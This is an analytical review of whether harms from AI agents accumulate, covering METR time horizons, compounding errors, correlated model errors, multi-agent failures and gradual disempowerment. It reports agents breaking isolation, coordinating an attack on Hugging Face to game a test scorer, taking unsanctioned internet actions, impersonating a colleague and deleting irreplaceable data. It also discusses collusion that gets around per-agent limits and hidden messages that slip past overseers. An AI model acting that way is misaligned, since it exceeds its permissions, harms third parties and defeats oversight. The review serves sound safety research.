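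*DreamGuard* (2026) uses moving averages to combine warnings about long-term risk. If each new average is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest risk score, a single score of 0.5 raises the average by 0.1, but only about 0.01 of that remains ten steps later. This is reasonable for a risk that fades, like the poison that the body clears each day. But a copied database is just as dangerous ten steps later, so the average would reflect that danger only if the risk score stayed high for as long as the copy existed. An average also never exceeds the highest score in the run, so it cannot limit the total risk of many small steps.

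None of these experiments measured the harm of the same actions separately and together, which a direct test of additivity requires. The experiments on groups of three software updates show that such a test is possible on a small scale. Ten actions would require testing 1,024 combinations, even if their order were ignored.

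## Do one AI agent's failures add up over a long task?

Few studies directly test whether one agent's harms add up, but researchers have plenty of data on how often agents fail at tasks of different lengths. An agent can fail without damaging anything, or cause damage while completing its task. The failure data still matter for a budget because they can show whether the risk of something going wrong builds up evenly as an agent works.

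### The half-life model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explains METR's results with a constant hazard rate. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however much of it is already done. These are human minutes, so a task counts as an hour long if a person needs an hour for it, even if the agent finishes in five minutes. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

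2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon, which Ord compares to the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

The failure rate would be constant if a task consisted of many small steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, and any failure ruined the whole task. Each minute would then add the same hazard. One 60-minute task would carry the same risk as six 10-minute tasks combined, so a limit on total working time would also limit the chance of any failure.

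The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. Because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at one length should succeed about half the time at three times that length. More exactly, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 of the 50% horizon. METR's measurements for three of Anthropic's models compare as follows:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
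|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5.2 h | About 3 h 6 min |

Ord considered the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet within the margin of error. But METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the model predicts about three times. For Opus 4.5, which METR tested on an older version of its task suite, the prediction is more than three times too high. The gap for Mythos Preview may be wider than it looks, because METR could establish only a minimum for its 50% horizon.

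All three errors are in the same direction. Agents fail at fairly short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would imply. People also deviate from the model. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give about 6% success at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% of tasks that long.

### Falling risk or a mixture of tasks?

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he describes another researcher's fit to METR's data, which used a curve with one more parameter:

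e^(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the timescale, and k determines whether the hazard rate stays constant during the task (k = 1), falls (k below 1) or rises (k above 1). Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and were significantly below 1 for every model. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon.

The choice of curve matters most at the low failure rates that a safety budget would need. This curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under this curve as under METR's. In 2025, METR had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

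If the hazard rate fell during a task, an agent that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. However, METR's curve compares different tasks, so it can take this shape even if the risk never changes within any of them. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Its overall success rate drops to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours. The 80% horizon is only 22% of the 50% horizon, although every task has a constant hazard rate. At short lengths, most failures come from the hard tasks. At longer lengths, the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so its overall success rate declines slowly as it fails more of the easy ones.

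Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper, and Zhao (2026) shows how general it is in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. METR's curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). If the 80% horizon on such a curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, some mixture of constant-rate tasks produces exactly the same curve. Both Opus 4.5, at 9%, and Mythos Preview, at 19% or less, meet this condition. But a different mixture of tasks, in which the risk rises, would also produce that curve. The gap between the two horizons therefore can't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

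### Running the same task twice

Zhao gets further by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If a task has a constant hazard rate, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

2^(−t/h) × 2^(−t/h) = 2^(−2t/h),

which is also the chance of one success at twice the length. This remains true on average across easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The agent in the example completes 73% of one-hour tasks on a single attempt. It succeeds on both of two attempts 58% of the time, and 58% is also its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the risk rises within each task, the chance of two successes is higher than the success rate at twice the length. If the risk falls, it is lower.

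The test found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model in METR's published data. In the older of two data releases, all five leading models showed signs of rising risk. Zhao also cites a separate analysis in which the 50% horizon for succeeding in all four of four attempts was about 2.3 times shorter than the horizon for a single attempt. With constant hazard rates, it would be four times shorter.

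Repeated runs of the same task tended to have the same outcome, which suggests that tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Differences that large should make the success rate decline very gradually as tasks get longer. It declines faster than that, and one explanation is that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on.

The newer data are less clear. Runs started together can share a technical fault, so Zhao preferred to compare runs from different batches, which was possible for only five leading models. Three of them showed signs of rising risk. When Zhao used only tasks that people had timed and compared all pairs of runs, none of the ten leading models showed these signs. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the results could look the same even if the risk doesn't rise during any one task.

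Experiments that vary the length of the same kind of task avoid part of this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and compared three shapes for the decline in success: a constant chance of failure at each step, a straight line, and a sudden drop at some length. The constant chance fitted best in 28 of 36 model and task-type combinations. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed. A fixed charge per step would suit the 28 cases, but in those eight it would overstate the risk before the drop and understate it afterwards. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model, so a charge measured on one type of task might not suit another.

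*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the independence of errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. The evidence it reviews suggests instead that some runs go well and others go badly wrong, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict. One possible reason is that errors cause further errors.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so each mistake counted only once.

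Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so their mistakes did not accumulate at a constant rate.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the transcript or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of them was wrong. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained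 no errors, but they too got worse when it did.

Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. They suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes includes more mistakes.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewards these models for solving the task rather than continuing the text, or because each turn begins without the reasoning from previous turns. Deleting earlier turns also helped ordinary models, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

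It is less clear that reasoning protects agents doing more complicated work. Keeping a running total requires only the last total and one new number, but an agent repairing software has to build on all its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in three more realistic agent tests. In the *History Anchors* experiments, a log of harmful actions could sway even recent models.

Errors cluster much more strongly in studies of real agent runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the two fields with labels for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites a similar ratio of 7.1 from a model fitted to software-repair data. In that data, treating repeated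 attempts as independent overestimated the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

Such ratios do not measure how often one error causes another. Suppose 90% of runs have a 2% chance of an error at every step, and the other 10% have a much harder task and a 60% chance. Across all the runs, an error is then about ten times as likely after another error as after a step without one, although no error has caused any other. The same confusion between a mixture and a changing risk affects METR's curves. In the real runs, some of the later errors were also direct consequences of the first, such as invalid commands that followed from a bad plan.

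A budget has to account for clustered errors, whatever causes them. Suppose the chance of an error is 2% after a correct step and 24% after a wrong one. Over a long run, about 2.6% of steps are wrong, so a fixed charge of 2.6 percentage points per step is right on average. Immediately after an error, however, the risk is more than nine times the charge. A gatekeeper with information about the error should raise the charge, and it should also adjust the charge for anything else in the agent's history that changes the risk.

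### Errors that agents correct

Correcting errors has the opposite effect, because an early mistake need not ruin the task. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of steps. If every error is fatal, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it has an independent 50% chance of correcting each error, the rate of fatal errors falls to 0.5% per step and it succeeds 61% of the time. This correction makes each step less risky, but the steps' hazards still add up. They would stop adding up if, for example, an agent's second error were harder to correct than its first.

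Agents often fail to recover from their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of those runs. Recovery depended on the task. Agents working on software often missed their mistakes but recovered because test results and error messages exposed the problem. Agents operating computers were more likely to notice a mistake but remained stuck because they received less useful feedback.

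Recovering from one error may even help an agent recover from the next. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. This suggests that agents learn from a correction during a run. It could also mean that some types of error are easier to fix, in which case an agent that fixed one would probably fix another of that type anyway.

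An early error can persist for most of a run, even when the information needed to correct it is available. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the labelling, and the sample contained only failures, so these figures don't measure how often agents recover in general.

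### Unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

A wrong running total harms nobody, and harmful acts may not cluster the way these errors do. Some evidence on harmful acts comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs.

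If the same number of actions had fallen independently and at random across the runs, the expected number of runs with at least one would have been

122 × [1 − (121/122)^19] ≈ 18.

Differences between models explain part of the gap. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across its 43 runs. The other two actions both occurred in one of the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 therefore occurred in nine runs, whereas random scattering across its 43 runs would have put them in about 14. This gap is smaller, but it would still rarely arise by chance.

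How AISI counted the actions also matters. It says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. If several steps of a single plan count as separate actions, they will fall in the same run. The runs also differed and were not fully independent. Some had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules, and later agents used material that an earlier agent had left behind.

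These figures can't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that describing the agents as "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions behind the incident. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Anthropic has said it plans to assess the transcripts itself.

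Even so, the clustering affects which kind of limit would have worked. The runs averaged 0.16 unsanctioned actions each, but 112 runs had none and the other 10 averaged 1.9. Stopping each run at its first unsanctioned action would have prevented at least 9 of the 19. If the actions had been scattered randomly across the runs, the same rule would have prevented only one or two. But the rule would have required someone to notice the first action immediately, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these runs as they happened.

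### How one agent's harms combine

The combined harm from an agent's actions depends on what the actions are as well as how often they occur. The harm from duplicate payments is close to additive. Wang and colleagues note that when some systems return an agent to an earlier state, it can repeat completed actions, including payments. If it pays a $200 invoice three extra times, the company loses $600. The losses add up even though the payments share a cause and so are far from independent. A budget in dollars would work well until the account ran low. If the third duplicate left the company unable to pay its staff, it would do much more harm than the first.

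Deleting data often involves a threshold of this kind. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. This destroyed weeks of computation, but the test still scored the run as a success. If there had been three copies, nearly all the harm would have come from deleting the last one. A limit could protect that last copy by counting the copies deleted, but not by counting the amount of data deleted, because clearing temporary files might free just as much space.

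Thresholds also limit the value of error correction. An agent can recalculate a total it notices is wrong, but it can't recover an experiment after deleting the only copy, even if it notices the mistake.

Order matters when one action gives an agent the power to do another. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it used the administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, without ever changing the name back.

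If only administrators can rename accounts, an agent that tries to rename one before gaining administrator access will fail, but an agent that gains access first will change the company's records. The damage in this run was small, but the same access would also make a mistaken command to delete accounts dangerous. As with reading private data, the deduction from the agent's budget could come either when it gains the access or when it later uses it.

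Some actions are harmful only in combination, whatever their order, as in the database leak. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that the text models produce can also combine this way, and that small deviations over many steps can lead to an unsafe result.

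## Do harms add up across many AI systems?

Companies often use one AI system to check the work of another, hoping the two will rarely miss the same problem. If two checkers each miss one harmful action in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same one in a million.

Nuclear engineers correct this multiplication when failures can share a cause. A reactor may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood or a repeated maintenance error can disable both. The *common-cause factor*, β, is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its twin. If each component fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

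βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With p at one in 1,000 and β at 0.1, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The two checkers therefore both miss about one harmful action in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if their failures were independent.

A third checker with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared causes would affect it too. Halving every checker's miss rate would roughly halve the joint rate. Making the checkers less alike, so that β fell from 0.1 to 0.01, would cut the joint rate to about one in 90,000.

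This matters for any budget that assigns less risk to actions that have passed two checks. If 10,000 harmful actions reach the checkers and the budget assigns each a one-in-a-million risk, the total is 0.01. With β at 0.1, about one of those actions will get through. Adding the risks is still valid, but the risk assigned to each action is a hundred times too small.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

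In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of different language models. One dataset, from the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Another covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

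In the Hugging Face data, pairs of models agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other set, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues cite work by Goel and others that used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both studies date from 2025, so they do not cover the models in use in late 2026.

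These percentages are not values of β, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas β depends on how often both are wrong at once. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

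In another test, closer to the case of the two checkers, the researchers used one model's answers to grade other models. Such a grader accepts any wrong answer that matches its own, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms that used language models to rank the same job applicants, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Part of this overlap in rejections is legitimate, because 20 competent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants.

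The total number of rejections is the same in both cases. Every firm rejects three-quarters of the applicants, so the average applicant receives 15 rejections out of 20. If missing one interview is a nuisance but missing all 20 means unemployment, the harm depends on how the rejections are distributed, and a budget that counted rejections would not show this difference.

### The Hugging Face incident

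In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. These agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's systems and a limited amount of private data.

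Many of the agents had the same problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

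The agents influenced one another, though similar models with similar problems might also have behaved alike without any contact, as two pumps may fail in the same flood. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it doubted it was allowed to continue, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Some other agents read the messages and refused to take part.

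The agents may have done more together than the sum of what they would have done separately. METR thinks they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. A lone agent could not have done this, since it would have had no others to help. OpenAI likewise says that sharing discoveries and dividing the work took the agents well beyond what any one of them might have achieved.

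The evidence for synergy rests on judgement rather than measurement, because nobody ran the same agents in real isolation for comparison. METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to trick the scorer during the period METR studied. They also got in each other's way. In a small case of antagonism, one agent complained that another group was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

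### What separate budgets would have recorded

Suppose each agent had started with its own budget, reduced by the harm each of its actions would do alone. The agents sent an average of about 58 messages and files each, and most of these would have used little or none of the budget. An agent that passed on a useful discovery would have kept almost its whole budget, even though it had made the next agent's actions more dangerous. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI warns that groups of agents can combine weaknesses that do not look dangerous individually.

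However, some steps in the attack were dangerous in themselves. OpenAI normally offers a review system in which a second model checks risky actions, but did not use it in these tests. When OpenAI later tried the system on some of the agents' records, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. A gatekeeper with similar judgement could have counted those actions heavily against each agent's budget and stopped many of the agents individually. In the database leak, by contrast, no action uses any of the budget until the harm occurs.

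Even if each agent's risk is counted accurately, the total risk that separate limits allow grows with the number of agents. If each agent may run a 1% risk of causing serious harm, 700 agents could cause seven serious harms on average without any exceeding its limit. Agents could also pass each dangerous step to one that had not yet used its allowance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of evasion collusion, meaning that agents coordinate to get around limits that apply to each individually. METR describes a similar case, in which agents looked for others with little time left on their own tasks and persuaded them to run the experiments most likely to end in failure.

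A single budget for the whole test would remove that loophole, but it would be very tight. If 20,000 agents shared a total risk of 1%, each agent's share would average one in two million. OpenAI would also have needed a reason to treat the agents as one group, but it believed they were isolated. The safest rule would be to count all of them against one budget from the start, whether or not anyone expected them to communicate.

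### Harms that need more than one agent

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures among several agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Each can cause harm that no agent would cause alone, but the three differ in whether a budget could prevent it.

Agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. Self-driving cars are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but they crash if some keep left and others keep right. Neither rule is harmful by itself, so a budget cannot assign the harm to either one, and the remedy is to agree on a rule.

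In a conflict, agents' goals are incompatible, often because they compete for something scarce. Suppose two farms use AI agents to pump water from a well that refills by 100 units a day. If each agent pumps 60 units, the well can supply either farm but not both. The harm starts only when total pumping passes a threshold, but the amounts pumped are easy to add up, and a shared limit of 100 units a day would prevent the harm.

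Collusion has no such unit. Suppose two shops' pricing agents both charge $10 for the same product. If one raises its price to $12, customers can buy from the other and lose nothing. If both raise their prices to $12, every customer pays $2 more. As in the database leak, neither action does harm alone, but the two together do. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between AI agents in simulated markets, adds that agents may coordinate through hidden messages, so an overseer who reads their conversations may not notice.

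Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, one of which is network effects. An error can spread when agents rely on each other's reports. If each error leads to an average of r further errors, with r below 1, then a single initial error leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

Suppose 10 agents read each report, and each has a 5% chance of repeating any error in a report of its own. Each error then leads directly to 0.5 more on average (r = 0.5), and the average total, including the original, is two. With 18 readers, r is 0.9 and the average total is ten. With 20, r reaches 1, and only the size of the network limits the average total. A charge per error that was right with 10 readers would be a fifth of what is needed with 18, even though no individual agent had become less reliable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* concludes that tests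 of single agents can't predict failures of this kind.

### Small harms that weaken society

Some researchers think the greatest danger from AI could come from harms that each look manageable but build up over years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The *decisive* type is a sudden catastrophe caused by an extremely capable AI. In the *accumulative* type, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could otherwise have survived triggers a collapse.

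Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given criminals a way to attack infrastructure, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Distrust keeps governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

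This is a claim about thresholds and synergy, despite the word "accumulative". Suppose a society has 100 units of resilience and needs 30 to survive a major blackout. Eight different harms each remove 10 units. After any one of them, the society has 90 units left and survives the blackout. After all eight, it has 20, and the same blackout destroys it. Adding up the harm that each disruption would do alone would not predict this. Kasirzadeh describes the combined effect of a "perfect storm" as "far surpassing the severity one would expect from the sum of the individual parts".

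A budget on the causes could still work in this example if every disruption removed a fixed amount of resilience. A limit of 70 units would then prevent the collapse, just as a limit on the total dose worked for the poison with a threshold. But Kasirzadeh expects the disruptions to amplify one another. For example, distrust makes people easier to manipulate, so the same disinformation campaign would remove more resilience once distrust has grown. Societies also partly recover between disruptions, so their timing matters as well as their total. And nobody has a common unit for adding a privacy breach to a lost job.

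Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. The comparison fits climate tipping points better than ordinary warming, which is roughly proportional to total emissions.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower decline that needs no final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. For more than a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, companies would depend less on workers, and governments that taxed AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens.

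Here too, the danger comes mainly from the combination of losses. People who lost only their economic power could still vote for a share of the profits, and people who lost only their political power could still strike, but people who lost both could do neither. Kulveit and colleagues argue that one loss also tends to cause the other, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as a non-linear risk involving many agents.

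### Could society correct the damage?

One objection is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so that Covid-19, for example, quickly disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports the claim that damage can spread worldwide, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, since economies largely recovered.

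A second objection is that the accumulation of many small effects is too complicated to predict. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for systems that would monitor how the effects combine and warn of critical thresholds. This is a reasonable research programme, but she does not estimate where any threshold lies, and without an estimate nobody could say how large a budget should be.

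*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that a slow process protects people, because they would understand the problem much better once it had begun and could use AI to help solve it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage to coordinate, because the changes that create the problem also weaken the means of resisting it. The disagreement is partly about timing, since a late response could succeed if the warning signs become obvious while voters and workers still have power.

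People may also keep their wealth by owning the AI systems. Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, in an interview why this wouldn't be a strong protection, since the profits would go to human owners. Duvenaud called such protections a great idea. But *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which people grow richer while AI systems make more of the decisions, so income alone would not be enough protection.

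Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments, markets and culture could keep one another in check, but argue that influence can work in either direction, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. For example, if a government supports people whose jobs have disappeared, they come to depend on it, while it no longer needs their taxes.

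Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see a threat may form movements, change laws or refuse to use a technology, which could slow or reverse the trend. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to resist. But neither theory shows that the reinforcing effects would be stronger than the correcting ones. Jedlička still sees danger, since major social conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive.

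If Jedlička is right about resistance, early harms might provoke a response that prevents later ones, so the total would be less than the sum of the separate harms. If Kasirzadeh is right, the total would be much more than that sum. The evidence on both sides consists of scenarios and historical comparisons, which cannot show how large either effect would be.

### Where adding across systems works

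Electricity use adds up exactly. If 100 data centres each draw 100 megawatts, they draw 10,000 megawatts together, whatever their computers are doing. The carbon emissions from generating that electricity also add up. A company or a government could therefore set a meaningful annual budget for the electricity that AI systems use.

The same budget would not prevent power cuts, which depend on demand at a particular moment. The 100 data centres would cause no shortage on a grid with 12,000 megawatts to spare. If the grid had only 9,000 to spare, the last ten would overload it when all 100 ran at full power at once, even if their total use over the year was modest.

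Adding also works well for many small financial losses. Suppose shopping agents overcharge a million customers by $2 each. The customers lose $2 million in total, because one person's loss does not make another's larger. The total is the same whether the agents made a million separate mistakes or all had the same faulty software, although a shared fault makes very large losses more likely. Two dollars is too little to change most people's lives, so the harm to each person is roughly proportional to the money lost.

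The sum of the losses is a poor measure of harm when the losses fall on the same people or institutions. A customer who loses $2 to each of 500 agents has lost $1,000 and may be unable to pay the rent. If a shop has to refund every customer and goes bankrupt, its employees also lose their jobs, and the total of the customers' losses leaves out that harm.
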